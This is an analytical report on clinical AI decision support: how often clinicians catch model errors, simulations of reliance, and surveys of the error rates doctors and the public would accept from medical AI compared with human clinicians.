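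Wrong advice can also be worse than none. In a study of 223 doctors and nurses who assessed wounds, incorrect suggestions made them less accurate than they were unaided, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The review also states that correct suggestions made an accurate decision ten times as likely. But *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) reports the original figure as an odds ratio of 10, which would raise accuracy from 50% to 91%, for example.

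### Which errors reviewers notice

Clinicians who review a finished text catch some kinds of fault far more often than others. The figures below come from five studies described in Ashoo's *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) and Yesil's *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (2026).

| Reviewers | Fault in the text | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Junior clinicians | Hallucinations by GPT-4o | 15.8% |
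| Physicians | Planted errors and omissions | A quarter to a third of each |
| Emergency doctors | Abbreviations expanded wrongly | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Clinicians with the source document alongside | Omissions | 50.4% |
| Radiologists | Missing words | 61.8% on average |
| Emergency doctors | Unsupported additions | 18 of 22 (82%) |

In simulated encounters, 13% of the junior clinicians caught no hallucinations. The group was no better at catching errors when the stakes were higher, so a hospital can't assume that staff will check more effectively then. More senior doctors might do better, as the experienced radiologists did.

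The two rows for emergency doctors are the most informative because they come from the same doctors, drafts and patients. The trial randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model, and the analysis included 117 cases. Doctors edited 48 of the model's 58 drafts, so they were evidently reading them. They removed most of the statements that had no basis in the record but left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations, which looked plausible. There were only 22 errors of each kind, so the true catch rates could be from about 61% to 93% for unsupported statements and 13% to 48% for abbreviations, but these ranges don't overlap.

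None of the discrepancies in the final medical records was seriously consequential. But with 58 drafts, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

Most of the errors in the cardiology audit described earlier were slightly wrong thresholds or changes in the strength of a recommendation, which resemble the abbreviations more than the additions. If retrieval mainly removes obvious inventions, it removes the errors that clinicians would have caught most easily.

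### What citations do to trust

Retrieval systems cite their sources partly so that clinicians can check the answers. But in the false-reliance experiment mentioned earlier, physicians accepted wrong advice about eight times as often when it came with a citation.

Text that merely looks like a source may have a similar effect. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-written abstracts of invented research persuaded emergency doctors to act on them. The trial tested abstracts alone, so it is only indirect evidence about citations in a chatbot's answer.

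A citation protects patients only if the clinician opens it and checks more than the wording. Ashoo divides the checking into three steps. To illustrate them, suppose the system recommends the invented blood thinner tarovexan, 10 mg twice daily, for the woman with a creatinine clearance of 38, and cites the dosing table.

1. The doctor confirms that the table exists and contains a dose of 10 mg twice daily.
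2. The doctor reads the row and sees that this dose is for a clearance of 50 or more.
3. The doctor compares that condition with the patient's clearance and rejects the dose.

A doctor who stops after the first step would approve double the correct dose, with more confidence than before. The later steps take longer, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how well physicians spot a wrong conclusion when all its citations are accurate.

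### The nursing simulation

Tajima tried to work out how accurate a tool must be, given that people accept some of its mistakes. The study is a computer simulation and involved no nurses. It starts with a formula for reliance, the probability that a nurse follows the tool's advice:

reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10(A × E) + 0.10(A × C)

A is the tool's accuracy from 0 to 1. E is the nurse's experience in years divided by 10. C is the complexity of the task, set at 0 for low, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for high. Reliance therefore rises with accuracy and complexity and falls with experience. The second formula gives the rate of clinical errors:

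error = reliance × (1 − A)

For a nurse with no experience on a highly complex task, E is 0 and C is 1, so reliance is 0.671 + 0.301A. With a tool that is 90% accurate, reliance is about 0.94. The tool is wrong 10% of the time, and the nurse makes an error in 0.94 × 0.10, or 9.4% of decisions. (The simulation also adds small random variations to both formulas, which barely change the averages.) Tajima then ran the calculation backwards to find the lowest accuracy that meets a given target:

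| Nurse and task | Errors below 5% | Errors below 10% | Errors below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience, high complexity | 94.9% | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| No experience, low complexity | 92.5% | 84.5% | 67.0% |
| Ten years, high complexity | 94.2% | 87.9% | 74.0% |
| Ten years, low complexity | 90.9% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

The figures for novices on complex tasks add little to the accuracy targets. A tool that is 89.4% accurate is wrong 10.6% of the time, and the formula assumes novices accept nearly all of those mistakes, so they accept a wrong answer just under 10% of the time. The level of reliance is therefore the important input, and the evidence for it comes from outside nursing.

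Tajima estimated only the first two numbers in the reliance formula from data. They come from three experiments in which 3,502 online workers, helped by a computer model, predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The experiments mostly measured reliance by how often a worker's final answer agreed with the model's. In a yes-or-no task, someone who ignored the model and guessed would still agree with it about half the time, so agreement overstates reliance.

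Tajima chose the other four numbers on theoretical grounds. The 95% interval around the 89.4% threshold is narrow, from 87.7% to 89.8%, but it reflects uncertainty only in the two estimated numbers. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative, says they are not standards for nursing, and puts more weight on their order across nurses and tasks than on their values.

The basic formula also assumes that a nurse who rejects the advice is always right. A second version drops this assumption. If novices are right only 60% of the time on their own, the tool must be 91.7% accurate to keep errors on complex tasks below 10%. For nurses with ten years' experience on simple tasks, their own accuracy matters more. If they are right 80% of the time on their own, errors can't fall below 8.6% even with a perfect tool, because they sometimes overrule it and are wrong.

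The formula also assumes that nurses follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. If they followed wrong advice only half as often as the formula predicts, the accuracy needed to keep novices' errors on complex tasks below 20% would fall from 77.9% to 51.6%. A hospital would therefore need to measure how often its own staff catch wrong advice before using such a threshold.

### Whether clinicians catch fewer errors when errors are rare

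People who seldom see a tool fail have less reason to check it. In Tajima's model, novices on complex tasks reject 18% of wrong advice from a tool that is 50% accurate, but only 6% from one that is 90% accurate. Their error rate still falls from 41% to 9% with the more accurate tool, because its mistakes become rarer much faster than their reliance on it grows.

A lower catch rate can still cancel much of an improvement. Suppose retrieval cuts wrong answers from 20 in 100 to 4 in 100, as in the example at the start of the report. If clinicians caught 82% of the original errors but only 27% of the remaining ones, as with the additions and abbreviations in the discharge documents, the number reaching patients would fall from 3.6 to 2.9 per 100 answers. That is a drop of only about 20%, even though the tool would make 80% fewer errors. This is a pessimistic case. If the catch rate stayed the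 same, patients would also be exposed to 80% fewer errors.

The direct evidence that people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rarer comes from the speed-dating experiments, and the effect is small. In one, workers agreed with the model about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate and 82% of the time when told it was 95% accurate. In another, agreement rose from 64.2% with a model that was 50% accurate to 66.4% with one that was 80% accurate.

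The clinical experiments don't settle the question because each used a single, high error rate. Half of the cases in the Pakistani trial contained an error, as did 30% of the later mammogram suggestions. Doctors who see this many errors may become suspicious, so the experiments could overestimate how many errors clinicians would catch in practice. Testing a realistic rate requires many more reviewed answers. Observing 100 errors takes about 333 answers if 30% are wrong, but 5,000 if 2% are wrong.

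### Compounding errors and the benefits of assistance

In *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, Seugling (2026) describes an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* arguing that clinicians' reasoning errors and chatbots' errors add up instead of cancelling out. Whether they do depends on how much the errors overlap and what the clinician does when the chatbot disagrees.

Suppose a doctor working alone is wrong in 20% of cases, the model is wrong in 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the doctor always picks the better answer when they disagree, the final decision is wrong only when both are wrong, in 2% of cases. If the doctor always picks the worse answer, it is wrong in 28%. Good judgement helps less when their mistakes overlap. If the model fails only on cases that the doctor would also get wrong, 10% of decisions are wrong even with perfect judgement.

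*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which models showed cognitive biases like those of doctors, often more strongly. A doctor and a model with the same bias are likely to fail on the same cases. Clinicians also reject good advice. epocrates cites a comparison in which GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while physicians using it scored 76%. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinical officers disregarded the tool's advice entirely in 23.2% of the reviewed red-alert cases, although physicians rated most of that advice as safe.

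People working with a model often do worse than the better of the two would alone. epocrates cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which working together improved results when people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. Medical Economics describes a review of 52 clinical studies which found that physicians working with AI did no better than the better of the two alone.

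A hospital, however, usually has to choose between clinicians with the tool and clinicians without it, and those with it often do better. The 101 US physicians in the NOHARM team's experiment wrote better plans with GPT-5.4, and the earlier Kenyan study found fewer clinical errors among officers who had AI Consult. The title of the paper on false reliance states that language models improved physicians' accuracy. But Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found no significant improvement when physicians had GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial with a modest improvement and argues that the benefit depends on how the advice fits into a doctor's reasoning.

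Recording a clinician's judgement before showing them the model's is one way to keep it independent. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested such a system with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model assess the case separately, and the model then writes a synthesis of both views. This gives the clinician a chance to notice a disagreement, though a persuasive synthesis could still lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

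Doctors may also copy less in practice than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which software could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how the doctors would respond to a wrong suggestion.

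A tool can improve clinicians' average accuracy even when they miss most of its mistakes, if it is right often enough. The inexperienced radiologists were correct 79.7% of the time when the tool's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Assuming they would be correct 70% of the time unaided, the tool would have to be right about 84% of the time for them to do equally well with it. If it were right 95% of the time, their accuracy would rise to about 77%, but it would still be only 19.8% on the 5% of mammograms the tool got wrong.

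## What error rates doctors and the public say they would accept

Some of a tool's errors will reach patients even when clinicians check its output, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable. Researchers have surveyed doctors, hospital staff, patients and the public about this, but the surveys concern software that sorts patients or reads images, not chatbots that answer from guidelines.

### Chest pain in Sweden

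For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues posted a questionnaire in 2025 to random samples of 500 Swedish physicians and 500 other adults. About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) responded. Many earlier surveys had relied on volunteers from online panels rather than random samples.

The questionnaire described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain to refer, doing the same for sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It stated how well humans currently do each task, then asked how many cases an AI could miss or refer needlessly and still be acceptable. For chest pain, the benchmark was a nurse:

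| | Nurse | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, out of 100 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Needless referrals, out of 100 patients who need none | 66 | 50 | 50 |

The public's limit of zero is presumably a median, since the mean would be zero only if nobody tolerated a single miss. Both groups also demanded better-than-human accuracy for sore throats and ECGs.

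Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that a system could avoid missing any cases by referring every patient, but would then be useless. The respondents wanted both fewer missed cases and fewer needless referrals, which requires a better test, not just a more cautious one. The measure used earlier for automated judges, sensitivity + specificity − 1, combines both kinds of error and runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies referred, and specificity is the share of other patients not referred. The nurse scores 0.18, while a test would need to score at least 0.45 to meet the physicians' limits and 0.50 to meet the public's.

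No study could confirm that a system meets the public's demand, because a system that caught 300 emergencies in a row could still have a miss rate of 1%. Some systems come close on other tasks. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* cites sensitivities above 99%, with specificities between 28% and 67%. For heart attacks on ECGs, the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* found an average specificity of 96% and an average sensitivity of 89.4%, which is below the 95% that physicians wanted for chest pain.

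The results compare the error rate people would accept from an AI with the rate nurses achieve, not the rate people would accept from nurses, so they don't establish a double standard. Doctors can be just as strict about their own mistakes. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a Dutch survey, most general practitioners said they would accept a missed-diagnosis rate of 0.1% to 1.0% for heart attacks and closely related emergencies. The estimated rate in practice was 0.5% to 5.0%.

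### Knee X-rays and skin cancer

A Danish hospital poll asked the same people what error rates they would accept from humans and from AI. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes the introduction of an algorithm that diagnoses osteoarthritis on knee X-rays. The algorithm misclassified its first patient, and team members were surprised at how sceptical they became.

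Staff at a radiology department meeting in February 2022 were asked what error rate they would accept on these X-rays, first from people and then from AI. The 44 respondents in the analysis, who could include secretaries as well as radiologists, gave average limits of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. In an earlier validation, the algorithm was wrong 13% of the time, about as often as human readers.

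The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but only after the researchers excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted errors in 30% of human reports and 80% of AI reports. With that person included, the averages would be about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, and the p-value, estimated from the published figures, would be about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Everyone also answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their second answer. The poll is weak evidence of a double standard, and 6.8% is a poor basis for a safety limit.

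Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, asked Australian dermatologists what standard AI should meet relative to their colleagues. The 2024 survey received 122 complete replies, a response rate of 16.2%.

| AI's accuracy must be | For melanoma screening by non-specialists | For helping dermatologists diagnose |
|---|---|---|
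| Better than the best dermatologist | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Equal to the best | 23.0% | 30.3% |
| Better than average | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Equal to the average | 24.6% | 18.9% |
| Equal to the worst | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| No answer | 6.6% | 6.6% |

Just over half of respondents wanted a diagnostic aid to be at least as good as the best dermatologist, a standard that nearly all dermatologists do not meet. In an earlier survey, with data from 2019, 63% of 97 dermatologists wanted this, but both samples are small enough that the fall could be due to chance.

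The respondents set a lower bar for software used in screening by non-specialists than for software used by dermatologists, even though dermatologists are better placed to catch its mistakes. This makes sense if they were thinking about how much the software would help its user. Software that is no better than an average dermatologist would add little to that dermatologist's own judgment, but it could help a health worker without specialist training a lot.

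### When a stricter standard has a price

People asked only for the highest error rate they would accept can name a low one without giving anything up. Researchers address this with choice experiments, which ask people to choose between complete services that differ in several ways. From many such choices, they estimate how much each feature matters to respondents.

In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug, Sundby and colleagues gave 1,027 Danish adults 12 such choices each. Respondents placed 46.8% of the total weight on whether a physician or the system was responsible for the decision, 27.3% on how well someone could explain the decision, and 14.8% on whether the system had been tested for discrimination. They placed only 6.6% on performance and 1.5% on the severity of the disease.

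The public may still care about errors. A feature's weight depends on the range of options offered, and every system in the experiment was at least as good as a physician. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight. The experiment also covered severity only as a choice between restricting AI to less severe disease and using it for severe disease too. People who would allow both might still demand fewer errors where a mistake could kill.

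An American experiment offered the missing option. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to choose between visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash. Each figure shows how far a feature raised the chance that someone would choose a visit:

| Feature of the visit | Increase, in percentage points |
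|---|---|
| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | 19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | 11.1 |

Performance mattered most over the full range, but improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than the presence of a clinician did. The Danish and American results are therefore compatible. People care a lot that an AI is no worse than a doctor, but once it reaches that level, they care more about having a doctor involved than about further accuracy.

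British patients with eye disease showed almost no preference between human and AI readers when the error rate was stated. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, had 181 people rank ways of reading their retinal scans, with error rates of 5%, 10% or 20%. The error rate and the presence of a second reader each accounted for about a third of the weight in their rankings. On average, adding a human checker improved a service's score more than cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% did. The experiments on automation bias suggest that participants may have trusted human checking too much. The participants were volunteers, and about half of those who started the survey didn't finish it.

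For *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australians eligible for breast screening to choose between programmes with different waiting times, levels of accuracy and roles for AI. Respondents would accept AI in place of one of the two human readers if results came 10 days sooner. They would accept AI deciding which mammograms a specialist sees if results came 21 days sooner, which no programme could offer because the current wait is about two weeks.

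The averages combine people with very different views, so a single acceptable error rate for "the public" would hide their disagreement. Accuracy mattered most to 40% of the sample, 42% strongly opposed AI, and 18% were concerned about it.

### From survey answers to guideline chatbots

People's survey answers may not match what they do as patients. Pearce and colleagues note that few women have dropped out of trials of AI in breast screening, despite the distrust found in surveys. Many respondents also have little experience of using AI for health advice. Only about one in ten members of the Swedish public had done so, according to the University of Gothenburg.

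A limit of five missed emergencies in 100 is clear when software either refers a patient or doesn't. The error rate of free-text advice depends heavily on what counts as an error, as the respiratory study showed, so a hospital has to define that before it can apply the Danish 6.8% to a guideline chatbot. A more useful survey would show people examples of wrong answers, explain the likely harm, and ask how often they would tolerate each. It would also tell them what care patients would get without the chatbot.

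### Should machines meet a stricter standard?

One reason to hold a model to a higher standard than a doctor is that many clinicians may rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat 50 patients with a certain condition, and each doctor has an independent 2% chance of having learned the wrong dose. About 20 doctors will prescribe the wrong dose to a total of about 1,000 patients. If all the doctors instead follow one model that has a 2% chance of having learned the wrong dose, the expected number of patients who get the wrong dose is the same, but there is a 2% chance that all 50,000 do.

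Using several models protects only partly, because they can share an error, as in the radiology experiment by Wind and colleagues. But a developer who finds an error in a widely used model can correct it for everyone, while the 20 mistaken doctors would each have to learn of their error. The danger of shared errors is therefore a stronger reason to introduce models gradually and monitor them closely than to lower the average error rate, which would make a widespread failure less likely but would not reduce its size.

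Responsibility is a second reason. A doctor who makes a serious mistake may have to answer to a court or a professional regulator, but when a doctor follows a model's advice, the doctor, the hospital and the developer can each blame the others. The Danish public clearly preferred to make the physician responsible, but that doesn't make the advice safer if the physician can't recognise its errors. A lower error rate also doesn't settle who compensates the patients who are still harmed. Liability rules address this problem more directly.

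Machine errors may also be harder to detect. A radiologist quoted in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software always gives an answer and never "I don't know." If staff catch half of a colleague's mistakes but only a quarter of a machine's, the machine's error rate must be a third lower for the same number of errors to reach patients.

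This justifies a stricter limit only where staff catch fewer of the machine's errors. Heart specialists interviewed for *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* tended to doubt the software first when it disagreed with them, and they found disease on scans that it had classed as normal or low-risk. They could read the scans themselves, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for a dose may have no independent answer to compare with the chatbot's.

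Lenskjold and colleagues suggest another explanation for strict limits, which is that people forgive colleagues they know and like. This may explain the limits but doesn't justify them, because an error harms a patient just as much when the colleague who made it is well liked.

The main argument against a stricter standard is that it may leave patients with a worse alternative. For example, a system might refer 90 of 100 chest pain emergencies and needlessly refer 60 of 100 other patients. It would not meet either group's limits in the Swedish survey, but it would do better than the nurse on both measures. If a clinic rejected it and relied on the nurse's judgement alone, six more emergencies in every 100 would go unreferred.

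A tool can be worth having even if it is no more accurate than a clinician. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that modest accuracy can still reduce workload and widen access to care. Bracic and colleagues give the example of software that lets a technician diagnose diabetic eye disease in patients who may struggle to see a specialist. For those patients, the software should be compared with a late diagnosis or none, rather than with the best ophthalmologist. But it could make care worse if a hospital used it to replace good specialists, so the acceptable error rate depends on where the tool is used.

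Requiring a doctor's involvement, the safeguard that the Danish public valued most, could also harm some patients. Medical Economics describes an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* which argues that, at least in some settings, AI working alone may soon provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, and that human oversight could make care worse. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine also needs human judgement and intuition, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

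Health services still have a practical reason to take strict public demands seriously, because patients can stay away from services they object to. Pearce and colleagues estimate that introducing AI against people's preferences could cut breast screening participation by up to 22%. If 22% fewer women attended, the programme would have to find 28% more cancers per woman screened to detect the same number.

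## Ways to set an acceptable error rate

Surveys record what people say they would tolerate, but a hospital deciding whether to approve a tool needs a rule it can defend. It could compare the tool with the average clinician, the best clinicians, or the care patients would otherwise get. It could also cap serious harm regardless of how well clinicians perform, or set a different limit for each task.

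The choice of rule can decide whether a tool is acceptable. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 6% of cases of some condition. The country's average doctor is wrong in 5% and the best specialists in 2%, but the rural clinic that wants the tool has only a nurse, who is wrong in 10%. The tool would fail a comparison with the doctors but pass one with the nurse. If one in 20 of its wrong answers is dangerous, it makes three dangerous errors per 1,000 cases, so it would fail a cap of one per 1,000 even though the clinic's patients might be better off with it.

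### Matching the average clinician or the best

Liu (2024), a doctor who runs a digital health company, argues that AI should be at least as safe and effective as the average clinician before anyone uses it at scale. Nobody expects doctors to avoid every error, and senior doctors already sign trainees' summaries without rereading the chart. The bioethicist Melissa McCradden says in Fronteras Desk's *A prescription for better AI in medicine* that doctors have to be reasonable, which means having good reasons for a decision. That standard applies to the reasoning, so it doesn't translate into an error rate.

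Liu acknowledges that the main difficulty with his proposal is that people and software make different kinds of error. Software that writes notes may invent a detail, while a doctor is more likely to forget one, so the same error rate can lead to different amounts of harm. One solution is to give both the same cases and grade the errors by severity. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* did this with ward round records for patients with acute poisoning. Errors with a high potential for harm appeared in 8 of DeepSeek's 256 records (3.1%), 5 of ChatGPT's 256 (2.0%) and 2 of the physicians' 256 (0.8%). The paper reports a p-value of 0.02, but an ordinary chi-squared test on the same counts gives about 0.16, so the physicians' lower rate could be due to chance.

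The result also depends on which clinicians take part. In *SafeMed-R1* (2026), experts rated a medical language model above first- and second-year residents for medication safety, consistency with guidelines and usefulness on 30 written cases. Ratings for correctness did not differ significantly. A hospital with experienced pharmacists would learn little from this comparison about whether the model matches its own staff.

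About half of the Australian dermatologists in the survey described earlier wanted a diagnostic aid to match or beat the best dermatologist. One argument for this standard is that a hospital can copy good software cheaply but can't copy its best doctor, so it has less reason to settle for an average tool. However, few patients see the best doctor, and the standard would make the others wait for a tool that could already have helped them.

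The best doctor's error rate is also hard to measure. If 20 doctors each have a true error rate of 10% and each diagnoses 50 cases, the one with the fewest errors will usually get only one or two wrong by luck, and so appear to have an error rate of 2% to 4%. A panel of specialists who discuss each case would be a steadier benchmark. The standard makes most sense for tools that advise specialists.

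The law may eventually raise the standard. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once machine diagnosis is demonstrably better than doctors', existing malpractice law will make machine diagnosis the standard of care. A hospital would then have to justify working without it.

### Comparing a tool with the care actually available

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. For a patient who will never see a physician, it matters little whether a tool matches one, as long as it is better than no care. Bracic and colleagues apply the same reasoning to software for diabetic eye disease. Wu and colleagues allow a similar comparison because they also scored a plan to "do nothing". Even the worst model in their main comparison had less potential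 for severe harm than that plan, so by this standard its advice would be better than none.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring go further in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* and defend lower standards for AI. The debate has so far centred on whether AI must be more transparent than doctors. A lower standard for accuracy is easiest to defend where the realistic alternative is a long delay or no care.

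A low standard could become permanent. If a health service approves a weak tool for poor regions because they have few doctors, it may feel less pressure to train more. It could reduce this risk by approving the tool for a limited period and requiring better performance as the alternatives improve. Before approving the tool, it would also have to measure the quality of local care to know whether the tool is better than what patients get now.

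### How often clinicians are wrong

One of the most careful estimates for diagnosis comes from Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*. General practitioners reviewed about 2,060 consultations at 21 English practices and followed each patient's record for at least nine months afterwards. They looked for missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available. Two of them read each record, and the error rate depends on how their opinions are combined:

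| What counts as a missed opportunity | Share of consultations |
|---|---|
| Both reviewers flagged it independently | 1.7% |
| Both agreed on it after discussion | 4.3% |
| At least one flagged it independently | 10.0% |

The published rate of missed opportunities is 4.3% of consultations. Reviewers judged that 37% of these caused moderate to severe harm, which is about 1.6% of all consultations.

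This rate is not directly comparable with a model's benchmark score. About half of the consultations involved no new diagnosis, and without them the rate would be roughly 8%. A benchmark has no such easy cases, because every question requires an answer. The reviewers also did not blame a doctor for missing an illness that nobody could have recognised at the time, whereas a benchmark may mark a model wrong whenever its answer differs from the final diagnosis. Nearly half of the missed opportunities (48%) also involved problems with follow-up, such as losing track of a test result, which a model could not prevent just by answering questions correctly.

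Other estimates of diagnostic error vary widely. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* cites studies that found diagnostic errors in 5% to 13% of outpatients and 5% to 23% of inpatients. For individual diseases, *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites miss rates from 2.2% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses. The review *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis* found rates from 0.57% to 86.2% for sepsis alone, partly because some studies counted late diagnoses and others counted only missed or mistaken ones.

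The often-quoted estimate that US emergency departments misdiagnose 7.4 million patients a year is less reliable than it seems. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* notes that the estimate extrapolates from four small studies, all done outside the United States.

Prescribing errors are easier to define, but the rate still depends on whether they are counted per item or per patient's chart. In English general practice, a 2012 study cited in *Examining variations in prescribing safety in UK general practice* found a clinically important error in one in 20 prescribed items and a serious error in one in 550. In British hospitals, *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* reports errors in 7.5% of 44,726 items but in 36% of charts, because a chart lists nine or ten items on average. Consultants made errors in 6.3% of items and first-year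 doctors in 7.4%. That difference is small, but consultants wrote only 3% of the prescriptions, probably for different patients.

Measured error rates also depend on testing conditions. In the simulated exercise reported in *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, prescribers made errors in 28.3% of medication orders when working as they do now and in about 7% when using the tool. The 28.3% rate is almost four times the 7.5% found in the hospital study, so a model's benchmark score would look better against the simulated rate than against the hospital one. For a fair comparison, clinicians and the model need to work on the same cases under the same conditions.

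### From an error rate to expected harm

Even a fair comparison of error rates leaves out how much harm the errors do. A simple formula estimates the number of serious errors that someone acts on:

serious errors acted on = answers × error rate × share serious × share not caught

If a tool gives one million answers, 2% are wrong, 10% of the wrong answers are serious and clinicians catch 80% of those, the result is

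1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 400

Changing one factor at a time gives:

| Change | Serious errors acted on |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| Error rate falls from 2% to 1% | 200 |
| Clinicians catch 90% instead of 80% | 200 |
| Clinicians catch 50% instead of 80% | 1,000 |
| 30% of errors are serious instead of 10% | 1,200 |
| Use grows to five million answers | 2,000 |

Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% helps as much as halving the error rate. The table also shows that a tool can improve and still do more harm each year. If the error rate halves while use grows fivefold, serious errors rise to 1,000.

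The share of errors that are serious varies widely. In the respiratory study by Xiao and colleagues, major safety errors appeared in 5 of ChatGPT-5.5's 18 unacceptable answers (28%), 9 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 28 (32%) and 15 of Grok 4.1's 39 (38%). In English prescribing, fewer than 4% of the important errors were serious. Part of the variation comes from disagreement among graders. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* found that clinicians in Nigeria agreed less about whether an answer was safe (κ = 0.44 to 0.50) than about its other qualities.

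The catch rate has to be the rate for serious errors. If clinicians catch 80% of all errors but only half of the serious ones, the answer is 1,000, not 400. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 visits to 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024 and found that the tool had made a harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%). The recommendation was in the clinician's final notes in 67 of those cases, so clinicians had stopped only 42%. The reviewers also found that the tool's management guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of visits, so agreement with a guideline evidently doesn't rule out harm to the patient.

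The formula counts only harm that the tool causes. In the same Kenyan review, the tool fully removed a risk in the clinician's first notes in 118 visits, compared with the 67 in which harmful advice remained. If the two groups of risks were equally serious, the tool had a net benefit in about 35 visits per 1,000. It would have done more harm than good if the harmful advice was, on average, about twice as dangerous as the risks it removed.

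### Why one percentage cannot serve for a dose and a leaflet

Consider two tools that are each wrong in 2% of a million answers. One recommends drug doses. Half of its errors are serious, and clinicians catch half of those, which leaves 5,000. The other drafts leaflets about exercises for back pain. Only 1% of its errors are serious, and staff catch 90% of those before printing, which leaves 20. For the dosing tool to do as little harm as the leaflet tool, its error rate would have to be 0.008%, or one wrong answer in 12,500. (The leaflet tool's figure assumes one reader per leaflet. If the hospital gives each leaflet to 1,000 patients, a serious error in one of them matters much more.)

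One option is to let the acceptable error rate vary by task. Tajima argues that the accuracy a tool needs depends on the user and the complexity of the task. Doctors' miss rates also support this approach because they vary by condition. A tool that missed 20% of spinal abscesses would be a large improvement on doctors, but one that missed 20% of heart attacks would be dangerous.

Setting a separate error limit for each task is hard in practice because a chatbot doesn't keep to one task. A conversation that starts with exercises for back pain can turn into a question about the dose of a painkiller. A hospital also can't set and test hundreds of limits. It could instead group questions into a few classes by the worst likely consequence of a wrong answer, and apply the strictest limit to any tool that can answer questions in the most dangerous class. If the tool can't meet that limit, the hospital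 can block those questions and let the tool answer the rest.

Others would set an absolute cap on serious harm, such as one serious error per 10,000 answers. A cap suits people who think some harms are unacceptable however often doctors cause them, and it fits the Swedish public's wish for no missed emergencies. But a cap can rule out a tool that is safer than current care, and proving that a tool meets it is very hard. For example, *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* tested models on abnormal cervical screening results. GPT-5.3 made no unsafe major errors when its prompt directed it to the guideline, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate of such errors included values up to 6% of answers.

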